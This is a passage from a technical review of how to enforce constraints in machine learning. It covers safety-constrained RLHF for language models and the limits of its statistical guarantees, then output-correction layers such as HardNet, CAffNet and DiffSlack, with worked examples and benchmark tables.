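Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the change from C to max(0, C), but their comparisons don't isolate that change. On Alpaca-7B, they used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released, so the two models came from separate training efforts. On Llama, they trained both models but gave RePO a learning rate two and a half times as high as Safe RLHF's.

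RePO's safety rate on Alpaca-7B also fell from 96% to 72% when GPT-4 judged the answers. Both the judge and the prompts had changed, so the drop could reflect errors in the cost model, poorer safety on unfamiliar prompts, or both.

### Limits with a stated confidence

Another line of work keeps the average but deals with the error in estimating it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, split the prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, the constraint applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which makes the model more likely to pass the later test. The software then generates answers to the test prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

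average + t · (standard deviation) / √m,

where m is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model. With a setting of 10%, the probability of returning a model whose true average exceeds the limit is at most 10%, provided that the sample average is approximately normally distributed.

In 30 trials with a small language model, the method never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent, the result gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 10%, just enough to support the stated figure. But every candidate also passed the test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects a bad model.

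In a second experiment, the researchers lowered the limit in steps from 0 to −12 and trained one model per method at each step. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the high-confidence method met all five. GPT-4 judged the high-confidence method's answers more harmless than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and less harmless on 29.

The guarantee still covers only the average. Suppose a model has a cost of −10 on 95% of prompts and 20 on the other 5%. With 4,000 test prompts, the average would be about −8.5 and the upper bound about −8.4. The model would easily meet a limit of zero, even though 5% of its answers are harmful.

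Later methods change other parts of Safe RLHF. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of only their average, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward and cost during text generation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty in place of the multiplier.

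### Prompts that training never sampled

RePO's penalty is zero when every sampled answer is safe. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may still give a harmful answer to a prompt it answered safely during training. The penalty also doesn't directly measure safety on prompts outside the training set.

The covering argument from the second section is hard to apply here because it requires a limit on how fast the cost can change between neighbouring inputs, and adding the word "not" to a request can turn a harmless answer into a harmful one. The verifiers used for controllers and power grids also handle much smaller networks than Alpaca-7B, and a proof about Alpaca-7B's answers would have to include a cost model of similar size.

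The trained model can still be tested on random prompts. If none of its answers to 10,000 fresh prompts is harmful, the formula for clean tests gives 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of its answers to such prompts are harmful. A service that receives ten million prompts a day could still give 3,000 harmful answers. If the cost model is used to judge the answers, the figure covers only the harm it detects.

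The bound also assumes that the prompts in use resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues make the same assumption and warn that harmful prompts rare in training may become more common. Dai and colleagues partly addressed this by searching for prompts that still produced harmful answers and adding them to the next round of training. This resembles counterexample-guided training for controllers, except that no exhaustive search can confirm that every counterexample has been found.

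## Building the constraint into the network's output

In many engineering tasks, a formula gives the permitted outputs for each input, called the feasible set. A final layer can then move any output outside this set into it. Nobody can write down the equivalent set of harmless answers for a language model.

Researchers often test such layers on networks that solve optimisation problems. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) uses problems where the goal is to find 100 numbers y that minimise a fixed non-convex function while satisfying 50 inequalities, Ay ≤ b, and 50 equations, Cy = x. Only x changes between problems, so the network takes x as input and outputs y. It trains without solved examples, so its loss is the function to be minimised, plus a penalty at sampled values of x if no final layer imposes the constraints.

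### Correcting one inequality

Suppose a network has two outputs, y₁ and y₂, and must satisfy y₁ ≥ x · y₂. This can be written as a·y ≤ b, with a = (−1, x) and b = 0. The layer replaces the raw output y with

y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries of a. In Min and Azizan's example, x is 1 and the raw output is (3, 5). Then a·y is 2, which is 2 over the limit, and ‖a‖² is also 2. The layer therefore subtracts a once and returns (4, 4), the nearest permitted point. It would leave a raw output of (5, 3) unchanged.

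Since a·a/‖a‖² is 1, the dot product of a with the corrected output is a·y − max(0, a·y − b). This equals the smaller of a·y and b, so it never exceeds b at any input. The result holds regardless of the network's weights, training or Lipschitz constant. It only requires that a is not zero, which is always true here because its first entry is always −1.

For a single output with an upper limit, the formula lowers any value above the limit to the limit. In the bump network described earlier, this cuts the peak from 10.5 to 1, even though no constraint point lies on the bump. The output still rises from 0.5 to 1 where it should be flat, because the layer enforces the limit but doesn't make the prediction correct.

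### Several constraints at once

HardNet extends this to several affine constraints, which limit weighted sums of the outputs. If Ay must lie between l and u, the corrected output is

y + A⁺ · [max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Multiplying by A cancels A⁺, so every weighted sum lies within its bounds. Setting the two bounds equal turns a constraint into an equation. The guarantee is exact if some output satisfies all the constraints and no row of A is a linear combination of the others. A can therefore have at most as many rows as the network has outputs, and the test problem, with 100 of each, is at that limit.

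The table compares the methods on this problem. DC3, an earlier method, computes some outputs from the equations and then reduces inequality violations with repeated gradient steps. IPOPT is a widely used conventional solver. The error column gives the largest error among the 50 equations, averaged over the test problems.

| Method | Objective (lower is better) | Largest equation error | Test time (ms) | Training time (s) |
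|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | −14.28 | 0 | 1,182 | – |
| No constraint | −27.43 | 15.1 | 0.32 | 78 |
| Penalty | −13.13 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 78 |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0 | 9.61 | 3,607 |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0 | 6.69 | 1,344 |

The unconstrained network had a lower objective than IPOPT only because it broke the constraints. The penalised network satisfied every inequality but none of the 50 equations, as expected from a quadratic penalty with a finite weight. Its objective was 8% worse than IPOPT's, while HardNet's was 1.3% worse. HardNet's layer made the network about 18 times slower to run and 17 times slower to train.

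In another test, the researchers trained networks on 50 points of a one-variable function between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them from −2 to 2. The largest constraint violation was 3.16 without a penalty, 3.70 with one and zero with HardNet. The penalty applied only at the training points, so it did not restrain the output beyond them. HardNet also had the lowest mean squared error, at 0.16 compared with 2.36 for the penalised network.

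Min and Azizan prove that HardNet can approximate any function that obeys the constraints, provided the network can do so without the constraint layer. This answers the common objection that a hard constraint limits what a network can learn. For one inequality, the result holds because moving a point to the nearest point of a convex set never takes it further from any target inside the set.

With several constraints, HardNet doesn't always return the nearest permitted point, because it doesn't change any weighted sum that is already within its bounds. Suppose the constraints are y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + 0.01y₂ ≤ 1, and the raw output is (1.1, −20). This output violates the first constraint by 0.1 and satisfies the second, where the sum is 0.9. HardNet returns (1, −10), which keeps that sum at 0.9 but moves y₂ by 10. The nearest permitted point is (1, −20).

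### More constraints than outputs

Suppose two outputs must satisfy y₁ ≤ 1, y₂ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, and the raw output is (0.9, 0.9). With three constraints on two outputs, the inverse in HardNet's formula doesn't exist. The usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives (0.63, 0.63), which still violates the third constraint by 0.27.

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) solves this by trying subsets of the constraints. For each subset, the layer computes a point at which those constraints hold with equality. It discards points that break any other constraint and returns the remaining point closest to the raw output. In the example, three of the six subsets give permitted points, (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the layer returns (0.5, 0.5), the closest. A second network can shift a candidate along its edge, for instance to (0.8, 0.2), if that lowers the loss.

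If the feasible set is nonempty, at least one candidate always satisfies every constraint, so the guarantee is exact for any number of affine constraints. Zhao and colleagues tested the layer on a smaller version of the optimisation task, with five unknowns, five inequalities and three equations. They trained HardNet with an added penalty because HardNet's assumption about the rows of A does not hold for this task.

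| Method | Objective | Largest inequality violation | Largest equation error | Time for 1,000 problems (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | −0.349 | 0 | 0 | 25,707 |
| Penalty | −0.176 | 0 | 0.027 | 1.2 |
| HardNet with penalty | −0.318 | 0.0007 | 0.014 | 1.8 |
| CAffNet | −0.343 | 0 | 0 | 1,298 |
| CAffNet, fewer subsets | −0.343 | 0 | 0 | 714 |
| CAffNet, transformer | −0.158 | 0 | 0 | 1,298 |

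CAffNet was about 20 times faster than IPOPT but 1,100 times slower than the penalised network. The last row, which uses a transformer in place of a plain network, shows that a feasible answer can still be poor.

The number of subsets limits the method. This task has 1,023 subsets if each equation counts as two inequalities, but Min and Azizan's larger task would have about 10⁴⁵. The layer's output can also jump, because a small change in the input may make a different candidate the closest. Zhao and colleagues note this problem in controllers, where it can cause abrupt commands.

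### Gradients that the correction removes

A correcting layer can prevent the network from learning. Suppose the heater's network outputs 8 kW, the layer lowers this to 5 kW, and the right answer is 3 kW. A small change in the raw output leaves the corrected output at 5 kW, so the data loss has zero gradient at that input. Training can get stuck there even though 3 kW is permitted. With several outputs, projecting to the nearest permitted point removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary.

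*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) avoids this by never placing an output on the boundary. The designer chooses an anchor inside the feasible set. The layer draws a line from the anchor to the raw output, stopping at the boundary if the raw output lies beyond it. It then multiplies the line's length by a factor below 1 that approaches 1 as the raw output moves further from the anchor. The end of the shortened line is the final output. It is always strictly inside the set, and different raw outputs always give different final outputs. The method needs a convex set and a known interior point.

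For the heater, let the anchor be 2.5 kW and the factor (1 + d²)/(2 + d²), where d is the distance from the anchor to the raw output. A raw output of 8 kW becomes 4.92 kW, with a gradient of 0.026 instead of zero, which is still small. The layer also changes permitted outputs, lowering 4 kW to 3.65 kW. A raw output of about 18 kW produces 4.99 kW, and no finite value produces 5 kW. Being unable to reach the limit matters in optimisation, where the best answer often lies on the boundary, for example when the cheapest generator runs at full power.

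A sampled penalty on the raw output also restores the gradient, while the layer still provides the guarantee. The penalty lowers the raw output from 8 kW until it falls below 5 kW, after which the data loss guides training.

It is unclear how much lost gradients matter in practice. *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank-Wolfe* (2026) reports that removing a projection step improved results by at most about 0.1%, and suggests that projection makes the gradients less varied. Another step in the method still ensured that the answers were feasible.

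### Correcting step by step when the rule is nonlinear

A closed-form correction exists for only a few nonlinear rules. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, replace each constraint with its straight-line approximation at the current output, correct the output for that approximation and repeat. For one output with violation r and constraint slope J, each step subtracts

J · r / (J² + ε),

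where the damping ε keeps the steps short.

If the rule is y² ≤ 1 and the raw output is 2, then r is 3 and J is 4. With ε = 0.3, successive outputs are 1.26, 1.04, 1.003 and 1.0002. They approach 1 but never reach it, so the guarantee holds only in the limit. For an inequality, the designer can aim for a slightly stricter bound, such as y² ≤ 0.99, but this doesn't work for an equation because it has no stricter version.

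Even the guarantee in the limit is proved only for ε greater than L/2, where L bounds how fast the gradient of r²/2 can change. In this example L is 22, so ε must be above 11, and each step near the limit would then remove at most 27% of the remaining excess. With ε = 0.3, a step there removes 93%, but the theorem doesn't apply.

The gradient of r²/2 must also be nonzero wherever the rule is still broken. Suppose a robot must stay outside a circle and its predicted position is exactly at the centre. No direction reduces the violation to first order, so if this is the only constraint, the correction is zero and the position stays inside the circle.

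Goertzen and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot that plans ten moves around an obstacle. Each plan has 50 numbers and 80 constraints, and the layer makes 500 corrections. The table shows results for 100 starting positions.

| | Penalty | DC3 | HardNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost above the optimum | 24.8% | 13.6% | 1.4% |
| Largest error in the equations of motion | 0.209 | 0 | 0.058 |
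| Largest violation of the control limits | 0.109 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Largest violation of the obstacle rule | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.006 |

HardNet++ had much smaller violations than the penalised network and came closest to the optimal cost, but it did not eliminate the violations.

*ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025) uses similar repeated corrections for equations and stops once the error falls below a chosen tolerance. One correction is exact if the equation is affine in the outputs, even if it is nonlinear in the input. For example, eˣ · y₁ + y₂ = sin x needs one correction, while y₁ · y₂ = 1 usually needs several.

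### Skipping constraints that are far from their limits

Each correction takes longer when there are more constraints. In *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening*, Goertzen, Bae and Azizan (2026) address this for AC optimal power flow on a 118-bus grid, with 344 outputs and 835 constraints. Of these constraints, 372 limit the flow at the ends of power lines. Most lines operate well below their limits, so at each step the software leaves out the flow limits that are far from being reached and keeps 21.5 of the 372 on average.

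With this screening, 100 steps gave about the same violations and objective value as 500 steps without it, and the time per problem fell from 34.4 to 6.1 milliseconds. Most of the saving came from taking fewer steps, since 100 steps without screening took 7.5 milliseconds. Small violations remained, and the largest inequality violation in the unscreened 500-step version was 0.026. The researchers say the assumptions behind their convergence proof don't directly cover this problem.

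The outputs of the network with 100 unscreened steps still broke the constraints, so comparing its objective values with the solver's is meaningless. The network's values were 2.9% lower on average and lower on all 200 test problems.

IPOPT took 11.4 seconds per problem, about 1,900 times as long as the screened network. That ratio probably overstates the network's speed advantage, because IPOPT solved the problems one at a time on two processor cores, while the network processed all 200 together on a graphics card. In the study by Giraud and colleagues, a standard solver took only 3.3 seconds for a grid almost seven times as large.

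Screening can also make the answer to one problem depend on which others are in the batch, because the software keeps a flow limit for the whole batch if any problem in it comes close to that limit. An operator who tests the network in batches of 200 and then runs it on single problems is therefore using a slightly different function from the one tested.

### Predicting the margin along with the answer

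A margin can also turn an inequality into an equation. The rule y ≤ 5 is equivalent to y − 5 + s² = 0 for some number s, called a slack variable. In *DiffSlack* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026), the network predicts s together with y, and a final layer corrects both until the equation holds. Wiedemann and colleagues, by contrast, use their slack network only during training.

A good prediction of s prevents unnecessary corrections. If y is 4.2 and s² is 0.8, the equation already holds and the layer changes nothing. If s started at zero, the layer would raise y from 4.2 to 5, although 4.2 was permitted.

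If the layer solves the equation exactly, the inequality holds exactly. But the layer stops after 50 steps or once the error is below 0.001, and the proof that it converges applies only if the prediction starts close enough to a solution. Wang and colleagues therefore first train the network with a sampled penalty, to bring its raw outputs close to the feasible set, and then activate the layer while keeping the penalty in the loss.

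The method was tested on planning a car's path around eight obstacles, with 40 waypoints and 200 constraints. The table gives results for 20,000 new scenarios.

| Method | Successful paths | Time per path (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no constraint | 36.3% | 0.0002 |
| Imitation with penalty | 72.7% | 0.0002 |
| ENFORCE | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| DC3, 100 steps | 86.4% | 0.20 |
| DiffSlack | 93.8% | 0.10 |
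| Conventional predictive control | 82.4% | 1.5 |
| Hybrid A*, a search method | 98.8% | 12.3 |

DiffSlack failed far less often than the penalised network, but took almost 500 times as long. Some of its failures may occur because its constraints approximate the car by three circles, whereas the test uses the car's exact rectangle. The penalised network learned from expert paths, and DiffSlack from coarser guidance that is easier to produce. In a separate comparison that varied the guidance, the layer raised the success rate with both kinds.

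### Letting a solver choose the last layer's weights

*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) finds weights for which every output obeys the rule, so outputs don't need correcting. Interval arithmetic first converts the range of each input into a range for each value entering the last layer. A constraint solver then looks for last-layer weights that satisfy the rule for all values in those ranges and fit as many training examples as possible. Gradient descent trains the earlier layers.

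Updating the earlier layers changes the ranges and can invalidate the proof, so the software saves the network before that update. The guarantee then holds exactly for every input within the stated ranges, which come from the smallest and largest values in the training data. It doesn't cover, for example, a customer whose income is higher than any in the data.

In one task, a network predicted five household expenses. Their total had to be less than the household's income, and spending on going out had to be less than 5% of income. A network trained with a penalty for breaking these rules obeyed them for 93.5% of test households. But for 97% of all households, a verifier found a counterexample by changing each input by at most 10% of its range. In another task, songs by the Beatles had to be classified as rock or pop. Two networks trained with penalties obeyed this rule on 99.97% of test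 songs, but 42% of songs had a counterexample nearby for one network and 29% for the other.

DeepSaDe had no violations in either task, but it took 10 to 500 times as long to train as the baselines. On the household data, training took about 28 hours instead of four minutes, and the mean squared error was 38.4 instead of 30.5. A solver seems unnecessary there, because both rules limit weighted sums of the outputs and a layer like HardNet's could enforce them directly. The solver is more useful for the "rock or pop" rule, because "or" generally produces a non-convex feasible set.

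### The negative result from 2017

Some early evidence suggested that hard constraints were not worth the effort. Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017), in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, trained a network to locate 17 joints of the human body in a photograph. Six constraints required the left and right sides to match, for example with forearms of equal length. The best hard method was no better than a penalty. The hard methods were also 10 to 100 times slower on average and didn't satisfy the constraints on the training images.

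That study used "hard" in a different sense. Each training step solved for a weight update that would satisfy linear approximations of the constraints on a small sample of images. The next step used other images and could undo the result, and the network had no layer to correct its output.

Márquez-Neila and colleagues also blamed nearly identical constraints. For example, two lines that are 0.1 apart at one point and differ in slope by 0.01 cross 10 units away, so an update that satisfies both exactly can move the weights a long way. A penalty instead produces a compromise between the two constraints.

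The study is therefore evidence against solving constraints exactly on changing samples, but it does not test layers that correct every output. The geometric problem can still affect such layers, as HardNet's move from −20 to −10 shows. In these layers, though, the problem involves constraints on a single output, which a designer can inspect in advance, rather than constraints from thousands of different images.

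### When the feasible set is empty or in pieces

A layer can enforce a set of limits only if at least one output satisfies them all. Suppose the heater must supply at least 6 kW in very cold weather to prevent freezing, but the wiring still allows only 5 kW. For a raw output of 5.5 kW, HardNet's formula adds 0.5 for the lower limit and subtracts 0.5 for the upper one. It returns 5.5 kW, which violates both limits, without any warning. If the limits depend on the input, the designer has to prove that they never conflict or have the software check for conflicts at each input.

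Homeomorphic projection learns to deform the feasible set into a ball, which is impossible if the set is in separate pieces. *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) compared it with a penalised network on such a set, using three objectives, and neither method guaranteed feasibility. For a quadratic objective, 73.9% of the projection's answers were feasible, compared with 91.1% for the penalised network, which ran about 1,200 times faster. For an objective based on distance, the projection did better, with 76.1% compared with 40.7%.

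### Rules that no single output breaks

Every layer described so far corrects the network's outputs for one input at a time. That is enough for a rule that compares several outputs for the same input, such as one requiring the low, middle and high forecasts of tomorrow's demand to be in the right order. *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) notes that established projection methods exist for such ordering constraints.

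Monotonicity compares outputs at different inputs. Suppose the output must never fall as x increases, but the network gives 0.7 at x = 0.4 and 0.5 at x = 0.6. Either value would be fine on its own. A layer could raise the second to 0.7, lower the first to 0.5 or set both to 0.6, but when it processes x = 0.6 it doesn't have the output at 0.4. It would have to search every lower input, as the solver-based correction of Sivaraman and colleagues does. An architecture whose output can never fall as x increases doesn't need this search.

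Convexity and differential equations raise the same difficulty because they restrict slopes and curvature, which depend on how the output changes between neighbouring inputs. A limit on average harm doesn't identify which answer to correct.

Rules about long-run behaviour can require the layer to act early. When the controller sets the cart's movement along the rail directly, a layer can limit each movement so that the next position stays on the rail. At x = 0.45, it would reduce the bump's movement from 0.955 to 0.55, and the cart would stop exactly at the end. But if the controller sets a force, the feasible set is empty once the cart reaches the end of the rail moving outwards, so the layer must act before then.

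A barrier function can provide that earlier warning. For many machines, its inequality is affine in the control command, so a layer can enforce it at each state. Min and Azizan did this for a wheeled robot with two obstacles. The penalised controller had an average cost of 480 but violated the barrier inequality, while the HardNet controller had a cost of 519 and no measured violations. A conventional filter, which makes the smallest safe change to an existing controller's commands, also had no violations, but its cost was 948. The layer increased the time to compute the commands from 0.22 to 2.71 milliseconds. Its safety guarantee depends on a valid barrier function and accurate equations of motion, which must be supplied separately.
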